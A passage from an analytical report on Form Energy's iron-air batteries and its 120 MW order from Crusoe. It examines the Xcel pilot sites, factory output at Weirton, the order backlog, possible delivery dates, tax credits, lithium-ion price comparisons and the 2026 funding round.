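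The ten years are half of the roughly 20 that Form says its systems will last. Xcel may have been cautious about a new technology, or it may have chosen ten years to match the length of the pilot. Fresh Energy, a clean energy group that advises Xcel on the project, also says in *Xcel Energy’s multiday energy storage demonstration* that the pilot will run for ten years.

Form estimates that the Sherco battery could save up to about $1 million in fuel during a single polar vortex, according to Fresh Energy. A full battery holds 1,000 MWh, so that would be about $1,000 per megawatt-hour. At the approval meeting, a state analyst used $100 per megawatt-hour as an example of a high electricity price. Form's estimate therefore assumes a very severe event, and it may be years before Xcel sees one that tests it.

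#### What a 10 MW site looks like

US Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Determination* (2025), an environmental review that an official signed in October 2024, has the most detailed public description of a large Form installation. Each Xcel site would have up to five power blocks, with about 64 enclosures in a block, 6 modules in an enclosure and 50 cells in a module:

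5 × 64 × 6 × 50 = 96,000 cells

Dividing 1,000 MWh among them gives 10.4 kWh per cell, close to the 10.2 kWh that the second California module delivered. The plans for Sherco and Comanche therefore seem to be based on cells that deliver about as much energy as the ones Form has tested in public. Form's newer product description is based on 15 kWh per cell. If Form achieves that, it could build a 10 MW site with about 67,000 cells.

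The department estimated that each site would take up about 10 acres, although Energy-Storage.news gives five for Sherco. At those densities, Crusoe's 120 MW would cover 60 to 120 acres. Each site would also need a water line and, if the local supply required it, equipment to remove minerals. In operation, the batteries would emit only water vapor, hydrogen and oxygen. These requirements should be manageable for a developer that builds campuses on open land, but a site without spare water or space would be a poor choice.

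#### The federal grant

In 2023 the Department of Energy selected Xcel to receive up to $70 million toward the two batteries. The first $4.3 million paid for planning from June 2024. Further funding was subject to negotiation at the end of each phase, according to a fact sheet from the US Department of Energy (2024). HigherGov, a database of government awards, shows that the department later committed the full $70 million under an agreement that lasts four years and seven months, until about January 2029. That amount comes to $35 per kilowatt-hour for 2,000 MWh of storage. Breakthrough Energy Catalyst, a funding program that Bill Gates founded, had also promised $10 million for each site if Xcel met its conditions.

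In October 2025 the Trump administration canceled the federal grant. It was one of 321 awards, worth $7.56 billion in total, that the Energy Department ended that week (Tony, *Trump axe to blue-state energy funding support hits $70M Form Energy-backed project*). Minnesota and Colorado were to share the grant, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Trump administration cancels nearly half-billion-dollar grant to Minnesota for power lines* (2025), though some coverage treated the money as Sherco's alone. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that his staff had judged the projects on "business conditions" (Spewak, *Minnesota to lose more than $600 million*, 2025). Democrats called the cuts retribution against states that had voted for their party.

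A court has since ruled against some of the cuts. It found "no rational relationship" between choosing grants by location and the government's stated aims, according to the law firm Dorsey's *Energy Law January in Review*. The ruling covered only seven grants, worth $27.6 million in total, so it cannot have restored Xcel's $70 million.

The projects were already behind schedule when the grant was cancelled, so the cancellation does not explain the missed 2025 date. Form delivered its first commercial batteries in October 2025, the month the grant ended, and they went to Cambridge. It would have had to supply Sherco with nearly seven times as much storage by December. The environmental review barred construction until the department had confirmed the permits, and in November 2024 the Denver Gazette's *Xcel Energy’s 10-megawatt iron-air battery demonstration project takes off in Pueblo* (2024)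 described Comanche as still in planning and permitting. Fresh Energy says that construction at Sherco began in the second quarter of 2024, but the department's document is better evidence, and Fresh Energy may have meant other work on the site.

Losing the grant need not end the Sherco project either. Minnesota regulators approved the project before Xcel knew whether it would win federal money, and the company had told them that a grant would reduce the cost to customers. The estimated cost of 30 cents a month therefore appears to exclude the grant, though that estimate may no longer hold.

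In the most recent update, from March 2026, Xcel told Energy-Storage.news that it was working with Form on demonstration projects "that are underway". That could mean anything from design work to installed batteries, and Xcel gave no new completion date. The statement does suggest that Xcel had not dropped the projects five months after losing the grant. Xcel had also just chosen Form for the much larger Google project, so it probably still had confidence in the technology.

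### Form's other small projects

Form Energy's *Company Updates* (2026), its slides for Minnesota legislators, lists 44 GWh of announced projects in the United States, including 30 GWh for the Google project. The slides give sizes but no site names or dates. The 85 MW entry, by far the largest after Google's, matches a project in Maine. The 15 MW entry matches Georgia Power's project, which Northern States Power Company expected to follow the two Xcel demonstrations. A 5 MW entry is probably in California, where Form was already working with a group of public power suppliers in 2023. The Irish system has a later date.

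| Project | Size | Early target | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, Minnesota | 1.5 MW / 150 MWh | 2023 | First units ran in late 2025; due online in 2027 |
| Sherco, Minnesota | 10 MW / 1,000 MWh | 2025 | "Underway" in March 2026 |
| Comanche, Colorado | 10 MW / 1,000 MWh | 2025 | "Underway" in March 2026 |
| Georgia | 15 MW / 1,500 MWh | After Sherco and Comanche | Among announced projects in March 2026 |
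| Maine | 85 MW / 8,500 MWh | — | Among announced projects in March 2026 |
| California | Probably 5 MW / 500 MWh | — | Among announced projects in March 2026 |
| Ireland | 10 MW / 1,000 MWh | 2029 | Announced in March 2026 |

All three projects with target dates before 2026 missed them. The delays were related because all three projects depended on the same new factory. Once it works, later projects should not have to wait for it again, so Crusoe's deliveries could start closer to schedule than Cambridge's did. However, Crusoe will also have to compete for the factory's output with every project in the table that is still waiting.

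### Rival batteries

Two smaller companies have tested 100-hour batteries outside their own laboratories. Ore Energy, the Dutch company with a similar iron-air battery, ran a grid-connected one for three months at a site near Paris belonging to the French utility EDF. It fitted in a 20-foot shipping container and held just under 1 MWh, Latitude Media reported in February 2026. Discharged over 100 hours, it would supply less than 10 kW. Crusoe's 12 GWh would take more than 12,000 such containers.

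Bas Kil, who leads Ore's business development, said the company had shortened charging and discharging to 24 hours for some of the tests and had simulated a battery next to a wind farm. He did not mention a full 100-hour discharge. An earlier pilot at a university test site in the Netherlands had finished about six months before. Kil said the French pilot focused on smoother operation and better cell stacking. Latitude Media's report includes no measurements of efficiency, lost capacity or downtime.

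The trial offers some support for Form, because it is evidence that a second team can keep iron-air cells running on a grid for a season. It is weak evidence about Form's cells, since Ore designs and builds its own. The trial seems to have encouraged investors and customers. Critchley reported that by September Ore had raised another $43 million and signed an agreement with the Dutch energy supplier Budget Thuis for a large commercial installation.

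Noon Energy, an American company, said in early 2026 that it had run its 100-hour battery for several months. Latitude Media's report of the trial gave neither the battery's size nor any results. Noon's battery stores energy by cycling carbon and oxygen through a solid oxide fuel cell, a ceramic device that works in both directions. It has no iron electrode or water-based electrolyte, so its performance is almost irrelevant to whether Form's batteries will last. Noon's battery matters to Crusoe mainly as a possible alternative, and on this evidence Noon is well behind Form.

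### From 1.5 MW to 120 MW

Northern States Power Company's filing set out a sensible order for Form's early projects: 1.5 MW in Cambridge, then 10 MW at each of Xcel's two sites, then 15 MW in Georgia. Form could have learned from each project before building the next. Instead, it has taken on 300 MW for Google and reserved 120 MW, or 80 times the Cambridge capacity, for Crusoe before finishing the Cambridge project.

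The best argument for treating Cambridge as a test of larger plants is that Form's batteries are modular, so a large plant is mostly one block repeated. The Xcel design uses 2 MW blocks, and Crusoe's 120 MW would take 60 of them. If one block works, most of the others should too. Cambridge, at 1.5 MW, is slightly smaller than one block, so it is a fair test of the repeated unit. It is a weaker test of what the blocks share, such as the water supply, grid connection and coordinating software.

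Cambridge should also show how often modules break. The project needs about 330 to 490 modules, depending on whether each holds 450 or 306 kWh. If, for illustration, 1% failed each year, Great River Energy would see three to five failures a year, which a visiting technician could handle. Crusoe, with 27,000 to 39,000 modules, would see 270 to 390, or about one a day, and would need a permanent repair crew and a stock of spares. A year of operation in Cambridge would be enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 10% rate, but a fault that takes five years to develop could easily go undetected.

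Form claims in its slides that the system is available to run more than 90% of the time. At exactly 90%, it would be out of action for 36 days a year. The effect on Crusoe depends on how that downtime is spread. If a few modules are always under repair, the 120 MW battery can deliver only 108 MW, which Crusoe can plan around. If the whole site goes down at once, perhaps because ice blocks the air intakes, Crusoe could lose all 120 MW in the kind of weather it bought the batteries for. One small site over one winter can't show which is more likely.

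Crusoe's deliveries are due to start in 2027, the same year the complete Cambridge system is due, so Crusoe will probably have to commit to its first batteries with less than a year of data from a finished installation. Because it can choose where the batteries go, it could start with a block or two at a site that has other power, and wait to rely on them until they have operated through a winter and a summer.

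## The factory and the order book

All of Crusoe's batteries will have to come from Form Factory 1 in Weirton, which sits on 55 acres of former steel land with direct access to rail, highways and the Ohio River. Form announced the plant in December 2022 after considering 500 options in 16 states, according to Howell's *Form is energizing a growing number of projects* (2026). It broke ground in May 2023 and opened the building in September 2024, when trial production was still a few weeks away, as the News and Sentinel reported in *Form Factory 1 ready to begin battery production* (2024).

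West Virginia paid for a good part of Form's factory in Weirton. In February 2023, the governor signed a bill providing about $105 million for it, and *Iron-Air Battery Factory Breaks Ground in West Virginia* puts the state's total commitment at $290 million, including the land purchase. That is about $387,000 for each of the 750 jobs Form promised. Form says total investment in Weirton is $760 million.

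Form Energy seems to have had little trouble finding workers. *Manufacturing Renaissance*, an article from the trade association American Clean Power, says applicants filled 200 interview slots within 36 hours. The jobs paid an average of at least $63,000, about $10,000 more than men in the area typically earned. By March 2026, more than 400 people worked at the plant.

### From electrodes to power blocks

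The factory makes iron electrodes and the air electrodes that the battery uses during discharge. Jaramillo told Latitude Media in October 2025 that making each electrode takes about 100 steps, all of which Form has to control. The factory then assembles the electrodes into cells and the cells into modules. Electronic Design compares the size of each module to a washer and dryer side by side.

Form Energy's slides for Minnesota legislators show the remaining steps. Modules stack into towers, and the towers go into an enclosure with supporting equipment such as temperature control. Four enclosures share connections for water, electricity and communications. Several of these groups, wired to an inverter, make a power block, which can work as a complete system.

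Between January and October 2025 the factory made about 100,000 electrodes, or 100 kilometers of material. Jaramillo said Form needed to make roughly that many to be sure it could make them at all. If each cell needs one iron electrode and one air electrode, 100,000 electrodes are enough for at most 50,000 cells. At 15 kWh per cell, the figure in Form's newer product description, those cells would store 750 MWh, which is 7.5 MW of batteries. Rejects, test pieces and any cells with more than two electrodes would lower the total. Crusoe's order of about 800,000 cells would need at least 1.6 million electrodes.

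At that time, machines did most of the electrode production and some of the cell and module production, while workers assembled the complete systems by hand. Form had revised the complete system three times within a year. Jaramillo would not say what had gone wrong. Sequoia's *Partnering with Form Energy*, in which the venture capital firm explains its $100 million investment, says that Form went through "production hell" in the year after July 2024. Sequoia has an interest in flattering Form, so its admission of trouble is more credible than its claim that the trouble is over.

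### Capacity and output

Spector's figures for the factory's capacity, 15 MW in March 2026 and 50 MW "in a few months", are almost certainly annual, though no time period is given. Form's slides also omit the period for their target of 500 MW by 2028, but *Google is building a bevy of renewable energy in Minnesota* (Blum, 2026) gives the same target as 500 MW per year by the end of 2028. Monthly figures would make no sense, because 50 MW a month is 600 MW a year, more than Form's target for 2028.

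Form has not published its factory's actual output for any year, and capacity is only what the factory could make if everything ran as planned. Current Climate's *Data Center Batteries Enter The Iron Age* (2026), a Forbes newsletter, reported in March that production had "only just begun". In October, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) still described Form as ramping up supply, and Form does not appear to have announced that it reached 50 MW a year. If the factory ran at 15 MW a year until the end of June and at 50 MW a year after that, it would make about 33 MW in 2026. That is close to the most it could have made, and actual output may be far lower. Form has publicly named only one site that has received commercial batteries, the 1.5 MW Cambridge project.

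Form's record on factory targets is poor:

- **Production:** In October 2024 Form called its battery "ready for serial production", according to Energy-Storage.news' *US 'multi-day' energy storage firm Form Energy closes US$405 million funding round*. Jaramillo had said that deliveries would begin at the start of 2025, as Senator Capito's office's *Senator Capito tours reinvigorated Form Energy site, forecasts regional uplift* records. They began that October.
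- **Floor space:** Form told Utility Dive in 2024 that the factory would grow from 550,000 to about 850,000 square feet by the end of 2025. In mid-2026 NAM still gave 550,000.
- **Speed:** A Form spokesperson also told Utility Dive that 14 GWh of orders was about 18 months of production. That works out at 93 MW a year, six times the capacity Form had in March 2026.

Latitude Media's podcast description *Form Energy's manufacturing breakthrough* says that Form has completed a one-million-square-foot factory, but this is probably the plan for 2028.

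*Form Factory 1 battery manufacturing facility, US* (Barradas, 2023) already listed the target of 500 MW a year in August 2023. To meet it by the end of 2028, Form has to increase its March 2026 capacity 33-fold. The factory, running day and night, would then finish a 15 kWh cell about every nine seconds.

Form plans to expand the factory's annual capacity from 15 MW to 500 MW with fewer than twice as many workers. Capacity per worker would rise from 0.04 MW with 400 workers to 0.67 MW with 750, or about 18 times as much. The true increase in productivity would be smaller, because Form presumably hired some of its current staff ahead of production, but it would still require much more automation.

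### The second-generation battery

Latitude Media reported in March 2026 that Form would start scaling up a second-generation battery that year, designed for faster, more automated manufacturing, lower costs and better reliability. Form's slides from the same month describe the assembly of cells, modules and enclosures as "semi-to-fully automated". Either Form had automated a lot in the five months since Jaramillo's interview, or the slides describe the equipment for the new version.

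Form has not explained what it changed inside the battery. It may have increased the energy per cell. The cells in the California test delivered 10.2 kWh each, so 15 kWh cells would give Form 47% more storage from the same number of cells. That would fit Jaramillo's aim of getting more megawatts per square foot. He said in October 2025 that Form had planned to reach about 500 MW a year in its existing footprint and now thought it could go "meaningfully higher". NAM, by contrast, links the 500 MW to an expansion to more than a million square feet.

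Even if Form needs the extra space, construction is probably not the hard part. Form took 16 months to open its factory after breaking ground, and another 13 months to deliver its first commercial batteries.

The new version creates a problem for Crusoe. Form shipped batteries to Cambridge in 2025, before it began scaling up the second generation, so Cambridge probably has the first generation and Crusoe will probably get the second. Crusoe could still learn from good results at Cambridge about the chemistry, including how the iron and the electrolyte age. It would learn less about seals, assembly faults and anything else that Form redesigned to suit its machines.

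### The backlog

In October 2025 Form had a little over 200 MW under contract, or 20 GWh. After the Google and Crusoe deals, ESS News' *US medium duration storage endures woes, while Form's long duration grows* put the total at 750 MW and 75 GWh. By mid-2026 the total was above 80 GWh.

The announced projects do not add up to that much. Blum lists several that Form is due to install by 2028, including 5 MW for Dominion Energy in Virginia and 10 MW in New York. (The California project, for the utility PG&E, is therefore probably one of the two 1.5 MW entries in Form's slides, not the 5 MW one.) Here is everything that Form has announced:

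| Order | Power | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Eight smaller US projects, from Cambridge to Maine | 138 MW | By 2028 |
| Crusoe | 120 MW | Starting in 2027 |
| Google and Xcel | 300 MW | From 2028 |
| Ireland | 10 MW | 2029 |
| Total | 568 MW | |

Publicly announced projects total about 57 GWh, which leaves roughly 23 GWh, more than a quarter of the backlog, without a public project. Jaramillo mentioned "under the radar work" with utilities in his October 2025 interview, and some of the remaining orders may have come from that work.

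The backlog is good evidence that utilities and data center companies want a 100-hour battery, but very little evidence that Form can make one on time. It could also shrink, since Crusoe accounts for 15% of it and may have no obligation to buy any of that share. Even half the backlog would still keep the factory busy for years at its present size. Form would need 1.6 years to make the full 800 MW at a rate of 500 MW a year, or 16 years at 50 MW a year.

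### What "starting in 2027" can mean

If the factory built only Crusoe's order, the 120 MW would take 2.4 years at 50 MW a year, or about three months at 500 MW a year. The delivery date therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the factory grows and on Crusoe's place in the queue. Form has not published a year-by-year production plan or the order in which it will serve its customers.

The scenarios below are illustrations, not Form's forecasts. They all generously assume that Form reached 50 MW a year in mid-2026.

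| Output in MW | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb from 50 to 500 MW a year over 2027 and 2028 | 33 | 163 | 388 | about 580 |
| No growth in 2027, then a climb to 500 MW a year during 2028 | 33 | 50 | 275 | about 360 |
| No growth after 2026 | 33 | 50 | 50 | about 130 |

If Form increases production steadily, by the end of 2028 it can only just supply the 558 MW that Crusoe, Google and the smaller US projects need, leaving almost nothing for the unannounced orders. Form may have some leeway, because Newsroom America says the Google data center will come online in phases between 2028 and 2031, though according to Blum all 300 MW of the center's batteries will be installed during 2028.

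If the growth comes a year later, the smaller projects would leave about 220 MW for Google and Crusoe, which want a combined 420 MW. If the factory stays at 50 MW a year, it cannot finish the smaller projects by then, and Crusoe would get batteries only if it were served before another customer.

Jaramillo's statement that production is sold out through 2028 could be true in any of the three scenarios, because a company can sell out a small output as easily as a large one. The statement mostly confirms that Crusoe benefited from reserving early, since a rival that wants the same batteries now would presumably have to wait until 2029.

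Form could keep its promise to start deliveries in 2027 by supplying a single 2 MW block that December. If the factory made 50 MW that year and Crusoe got a fifth of it, Crusoe would have 10 MW and 1 GWh, a twelfth of what it reserved. Something like that seems the most likely outcome for 2027. Delivering the full 120 MW by the end of 2028 would require the expansion to run close to schedule, which no earlier stage of the factory has done, so 2029 or later is a better guess.

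### Two other battery makers

Eos Energy, a Pittsburgh company that makes zinc-based batteries, is further along with automated production. It started commercial production on a second line in 2026 and was aiming for 4 GWh of annual capacity by the end of the year, according to New Equipment Digest's *Eos Energy Launches Commercial Production at Second U.S. Battery Manufacturing Facility* (2026). Parameter's *Eos Energy Enterprises (EOSE) Stock Surges 11% as New Battery Line* (2026) reported that the first line passed its total 2025 output in the first 164 days of 2026. That is about 2.2 times the previous year's pace.

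Eos offers Form some encouragement because it got one production line working and then built another. Form intends to grow the same way, scaling production "in modular blocks", according to its slides. But Eos roughly doubled its pace in a year, whereas Form would have to more than triple its capacity in 2027 and again in 2028 to get from 50 to 500 MW. Eos has also disappointed investors despite its faster production. ESS News reported earlier in the year that it was missing its revenue targets.

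ESS Tech, an iron flow battery maker unrelated to ESS News, is the more worrying case. Its eight-hour battery did not bring the growth it wanted, and it sold almost nothing while it moved to a new product line designed for 12 to 24 hours. In 2025 it lost $63.4 million on revenue of $1.6 million, and its bank balance fell to $1 million before it raised another $15 million.

Form is also changing its product while it tries to expand. It has far more customers waiting than ESS Tech had, and it raised $750 million in August 2026. A bad year is therefore much less likely to ruin Form, but it would still delay Crusoe's batteries by a year.

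## Price, tax credits and investors

Crusoe's agreement with Form sets a price for the 12 GWh, but neither company has published it. A rough estimate for the full amount is $400 million, give or take a couple of hundred million, based on Form's own target and a news report of what it will charge for Google's much larger system.

Form's target is $20 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage, which would come to $240 million for Crusoe's 12 GWh. In April 2026, Jaramillo said in Heatmap's *Form Energy CEO on the Potential for a 100-Hour Battery* that Form was "quite confident" of reaching roughly that cost "within a very short period of time". In October, Form declined to tell MIT Technology Review its current costs, according to Newsroom America, so it probably hadn't reached the target yet.

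The target of $20 per kWh has some basis. Steve LeVine, a journalist at The Information, reported in 2021 that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had calculated on paper that Form's battery would cost about $25 per kWh to make, a quarter or less of the cost of standard lithium-ion batteries. But Form was already claiming $20 then, before it had a factory, and five years later $20 is still a goal.

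The best evidence of an actual price also comes from The Information, which reported that the 30 GWh system for Google would cost about $1 billion, or $33 per kWh. Fortune, citing that report, wrote that Form "will be paid" that sum. At the same rate, Crusoe would pay $400 million, about a tenth of what it raised in September.

Crusoe might have agreed to a higher price per kWh than Google, since it reserved less than half as much and wants its first batteries a year earlier. An expert quoted by Facilities Dive used $50 per kWh for iron-air in a rough comparison with lithium-ion, and at that price 12 GWh would cost $600 million. A price near $20 per kWh seems less likely today, because that is what Form hopes production will cost later. None of these figures clearly includes land, site work or a grid connection, so Crusoe's total bill would probably be higher.

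### The $77 and $123 estimates

pv magazine USA (2026) argued that the $33 figure is misleading and that the real price is much higher. It treated the $1 billion as what Google would pay after tax benefits, and worked backward to a price before them. ESS News, which republished the article, lists the benefits: a 30% tax credit for storage, another 10% for using American-made equipment, and the right to deduct the whole project from taxable income in the first year.

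The article doesn't print its formula, but standard tax rules reproduce its answer. A 40% credit reduces the deductible cost by half the credit, to 80%. Deducting that 80% at the 21% corporate tax rate saves another 16.8% of the price. Google would then bear 43.2% of it:

$33.33 ÷ 0.432 = about $77 per kWh

The article then added $45 per kWh for the tax credit that Form receives as a manufacturer, which gave $123.

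The $77 figure depends on two assumptions that look wrong: that the reported $1 billion is an after-tax amount, and that Google claims the tax benefits. Fortune's wording describes money that Form receives, and Form receives the full price regardless of its customer's tax savings. Google also doesn't seem to be the owner. An investor in Form told Latitude Media that the project will sit in the rate base of the utility, Xcel, which is the pool of assets on which regulators let it earn a return. Xcel would then claim the credit, and Google's payments would cover the cost.

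The $123 has a separate problem. Form's tax credit comes from the government, so it adds to what Form earns without adding to what the customer pays. Even if $77 were the right price, $123 would be Form's income per kWh, and calling it "pricing" overstates the customer's bill by $45. The same sum starting from $33 gives Form an income of $78 per kWh. (That this nearly matches the $77 is a coincidence.)

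The simpler reading fits the evidence better, but $77 per kilowatt-hour is possible because The Information's report is the only source for the $1 billion figure, which other outlets have described in slightly different ways. At that price, Crusoe's batteries would cost about $926 million.

### The credit for making batteries

Two federal tax credits support Form's business. Form claims one for making batteries, and the owner of the finished project claims the other for installing them.

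The manufacturing credit, section 45X of the Internal Revenue Code, pays $35 for each kWh of capacity in a battery cell and another $10 for each kWh in a module. A company that makes both can claim $45 per kWh. Form may get slightly more, because the credit also covers 10% of the cost of producing electrode materials.

The battery capacity that counts toward the credit "shall not exceed a capacity-to-power ratio of 100:1", or 100 hours of discharge at maximum power, according to the current text of the law on the legal website Counsel Stack. Form's product, at 4.5 kW and 450 kWh per module, is exactly at this limit. Jaramillo correctly told Heatmap that 100 hours "is written into the legislative text", but it is a maximum, and batteries with much shorter durations also qualify.

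A battery that lasts longer than 100 hours would earn no credit for the extra hours. Form's original plan for Cambridge, 150 MWh at 1 MW, would have earned the credit on only 100 MWh. The second module in the California test delivered 306 kWh at 2.81 kW, or 109 hours. If 2.81 kW was its maximum power, only 281 kWh would count, which would reduce the credit by 8%. In a letter to the tax authorities, Form Energy (2022) asked them to measure the ratio of energy capacity to power in direct current, before any losses in the inverter, because a manufacturer can't know how a customer will connect the battery.

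Cells must also store at least 100 watt-hours per liter, which Form's should do easily. A cell storing 10.2 kWh, as in the California test, could take up as much as 102 liters and still meet that minimum. Thirty cells of that size would fill three cubic meters, while Form's washer-and-dryer-sized modules take up closer to one.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Section 45X Advanced Manufacturing Production Credit* (2026) explains how the July 2025 tax law changed the credit. Congress left the battery amounts and end dates alone but added conditions:

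- **Foreign ties:** A company can't claim the credit if it has certain ownership or control links to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or if its batteries rely too heavily on suppliers that do.
- **Cells built into modules:** From the 2027 tax year, when a factory puts its own cells into its own modules, American-made components such as those cells must account for at least 65% of the module's direct material costs.
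- **Complete modules:** A module must include all the other equipment it needs to work, such as the parts that collect current.

Form seems well placed on the first condition. Jaramillo told West Virginia Public Broadcasting (Tate, in *Form Energy CEO*) that 85% of the battery's content was American, that most of the rest came from Europe and Asian countries other than China, and that Form now had no exposure to China. The second condition depends on how much of a module's material cost is in the cells, which is probably most of it, so the 85% figure doesn't settle whether Form meets it. If Form doesn't, it could lose the $35 per kWh for cells, which is most of the credit. The rule takes effect just as deliveries to Crusoe are due to begin.

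### When the credit exceeds the price

If Form earns the full $45 per kWh on Crusoe's batteries, it will receive $540 million from the government. That is $140 million more than Crusoe would pay at the reported Google price, and more than twice what it would pay at $20 per kWh.

The selling price is a poor guide to what the battery costs to make. With the tax credit, Form could sell at $33 per kWh, spend up to $78 on each kWh and still break even. The $33 price therefore doesn't show that Form is close to its $20 target, since its production costs could be three times that or more. The credit also favors iron-air over lithium-ion, because it pays the same for every kWh of capacity, however efficient the battery is. It is worth 136% of the price of a battery that sells at $33 per kWh, against about 21% for a lithium-ion system at the average American price of $219.

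Form can benefit from this credit without making a profit. The Congressional Research Service says that manufacturers can take it as a cash payment for up to five years or sell it to another company that owes tax. This matters for Form, which expected its first meaningful revenue only in 2026, according to Latitude Media (2026). But the credit depends on a completed sale, so Form has to pay for the factory, workers and materials first.

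What counts is the year of sale, not the year in which Crusoe signed. These are the amounts if Form sold all 12 GWh in a given year:

| Year of sale | Credit per kWh | Credit on 12 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | $45.00 | $540 million |
| 2030 | $33.75 | $405 million |
| 2031 | $22.50 | $270 million |
| 2032 | $11.25 | $135 million |
| 2033 or later | None | None |

A delay from 2029 to 2030 would therefore cost Form $135 million on the Crusoe order alone. Jaramillo told Latitude Media that Form did not want to get "overzealous" about production in 2026 and 2027, while it introduces the second-generation battery. That is sensible engineering, but it leaves Form only 2028 and 2029 to make large volumes and collect the full credit. If output reached 500 MW a year by the end of 2028, Form could probably clear most or all of its 80 GWh backlog before the credit starts to shrink, but at 50 MW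 a year, most of the backlog would be too late for the full credit.

Because the price is locked in, Form bears the risk of high production costs unless the contract lets it pass them on to Crusoe. If, for illustration, the batteries cost $100 per kWh to make, then at a price of $33 and a tax credit of $45, Form would lose about $22 per kWh, or about $260 million on the whole order. The contract price would be a bargain for Crusoe, but Form would have a strong reason to renegotiate or deliver slowly.

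Congress could also end the credit early, as it did for wind turbine parts. Form would earn $3.6 billion in credits on its whole backlog at the full rate. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation projected in December 2025 that the credit would cost $20.1 billion for all manufacturers from fiscal 2025 through 2029. Form's share might attract attention, though batteries seem to have support in both parties, judging by the 2025 law.

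### The credit for installing them

The second support is section 48E, an investment tax credit for storage projects. It covers 30% of a project's cost if the builder meets wage and apprenticeship rules, and another 10 percentage points if the project has enough American content. Advanced Energy United's *Form Factory 1*, a fact sheet from a clean energy trade group, lists Form's products as eligible for both.

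At a price of $400 million, the credit would be worth $120 million at 30% or $160 million at 40%. With the larger credit, the batteries would cost their owner $240 million, or $20 per kWh, which matches Form's target. That target may refer to Form's production cost rather than the buyer's price, since Jaramillo called it a cost. A buyer could pay $20 per kWh after the credit long before Form can make batteries for that amount.

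The 2025 law ended the equivalent credit for most new wind and solar projects but kept it for storage. Storage projects get the full rate if construction starts by the end of 2033, 75% of it if construction starts in 2034, and 50% if it starts in 2035. Crusoe therefore has plenty of time to choose sites, and the deadline that matters for its order is one that applies to Form.

Foreign content could also disqualify a project from the tax credit. For storage projects that start construction in 2026, at least 55% of the equipment cost has to come from suppliers without the prohibited ties, and the minimum rises each year to 75% from 2030. Form's batteries should meet this requirement easily, while many lithium-ion projects with Chinese cells won't. A developer comparing the two therefore has to deduct up to 40% from Form's price and possibly nothing from the price of the Chinese alternative.

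The tax credit goes to whoever owns the batteries. If Crusoe buys them and puts them on its own campus, it can claim the credit. If a utility or a financing company owns them, Crusoe would benefit only through lower charges.

### What lithium-ion costs

Prices for lithium-ion batteries depend heavily on what they include. A pack or rack price covers only the batteries. A turnkey price also covers the enclosure, cooling, controls and inverters, which makes it a fairer comparison with Form's product. Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025) reports that turnkey prices in 2025 averaged $117 per kWh worldwide, $73 in China and $219 in the United States, according to a survey by the research firm BloombergNEF.

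| Battery | Price per kWh | 12 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Iron-air, Form's target | $20 | $240 million |
| Iron-air, reported Google price | $33 | $400 million |
| Iron-air, pv magazine USA's estimate | $77 | $926 million |
| Lithium-ion system, China, 2025 | $73 | $876 million |
| Lithium-ion system, world average, 2025 | $117 | $1.4 billion |
| Lithium-ion system, US average, 2025 | $219 | $2.6 billion |

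Battery prices then rose in 2026. According to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), BloombergNEF's 1 December survey put racks for grid storage at $89 per kWh, up 23% in a year, and the average North American pack at $145, up 16%. The average across all types of pack was $117, which happens to match the 2025 average for whole systems from a separate survey. Joule Post also puts the Tesla Megapack 3, a grid battery, at about $278 per kWh before installation.

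The rise in battery prices doesn't look permanent. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply chains, told Kothari for *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that prices had peaked early in 2026 and were falling again. BloombergNEF's 2025 system survey forecast $108 per kWh by 2035 for American systems that use Chinese batteries. *Cost Projections for Utility-Scale Battery Storage* (2025), from a US national laboratory, gives a higher range of $152 to $349 per kWh for four-hour systems in that year. Under either forecast, lithium-ion in the United States would still cost more than three times as much per kWh as the reported price of Form's battery.

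pv magazine USA made the gap look smaller by putting four-hour lithium-ion storage at just under $80 per kWh. It may have confused two units. Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power* (2026) reports a BloombergNEF figure of $78 per *megawatt-hour*, which is the lifetime cost of a four-hour battery project divided by the electricity it delivers. BloombergNEF's purchase price for four-hour systems was $110 per kWh.

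These prices slightly overstate the cost of 100 hours of lithium-ion storage, because inverters are sized for power and a 100-hour battery needs far fewer of them per kWh than a four-hour one. The racks are still needed, and at $89 per kWh they would cost $1.07 billion for 12 GWh, well over twice the reported iron-air price.

The comparison reverses if Crusoe needs only a few hours. A 120 MW lithium-ion battery that lasts four hours would store 480 MWh and cost about $105 million at the average American price, roughly a quarter of the bill for iron-air. The two cost the same at this duration:

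$400 million ÷ (120,000 kW × $219) = about 15 hours

Iron-air costs less to buy above 15 hours of storage. That crossover falls to about 9 hours at Form's $20 target and rises to about 35 at $77. These figures leave out the electricity that iron-air wastes and any difference in how long the batteries last.

### The August 2026 investment round

On 12 August 2026 Form announced that it had raised $750 million in a round led by the investment firm T. Rowe Price. Energy-Storage.news reported that this brought the total Form had raised to more than $2 billion. Form plans to spend the new money on expanding the factory and installing batteries.

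The amount was more than Form had sought. In January, Axios' *Form Energy is raising up to $500M* (2026) reported that the company was trying to raise at most $500 million. Sequoia says it persuaded Jaramillo to let it invest after the round had closed, first offering $50 million and then $100 million.

Investors valued Form at $1.75 billion before the new $750 million investment, down from about $3 billion before the previous round in October 2024. The 2024 round added $405 million, bringing the company's value to about $3.4 billion. If Form issued few other shares between the rounds, shares held since then had lost nearly half their value by August 2026. The new investors got about 30% of the company, whereas the 2024 investors got about 12% for their $405 million.

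Even those figures may overstate Form's value. Davis Polk's *Form Energy $750 million Series G financing*, a notice from the law firm that advised the company, says the new shares were preferred stock. Holders of preferred stock usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or fails. Investors will pay more for a share with that protection, so a valuation based on its price tends to overstate what the ordinary shares are worth.

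An unnamed investor in the round blamed the market, telling Latitude Media that money for climate technology was plentiful in 2024 but has since moved to AI, and that Form doesn't count as a direct beneficiary of AI. The investor also said that without AI data centers Form's pipeline "would have looked roughly as it does". That is hard to believe, because Google's and Crusoe's data centers account for 42 of the 80 GWh in the backlog. Sequoia says AI has given Form's market a huge push. Both investors have reason to present Form well because they own shares in it.

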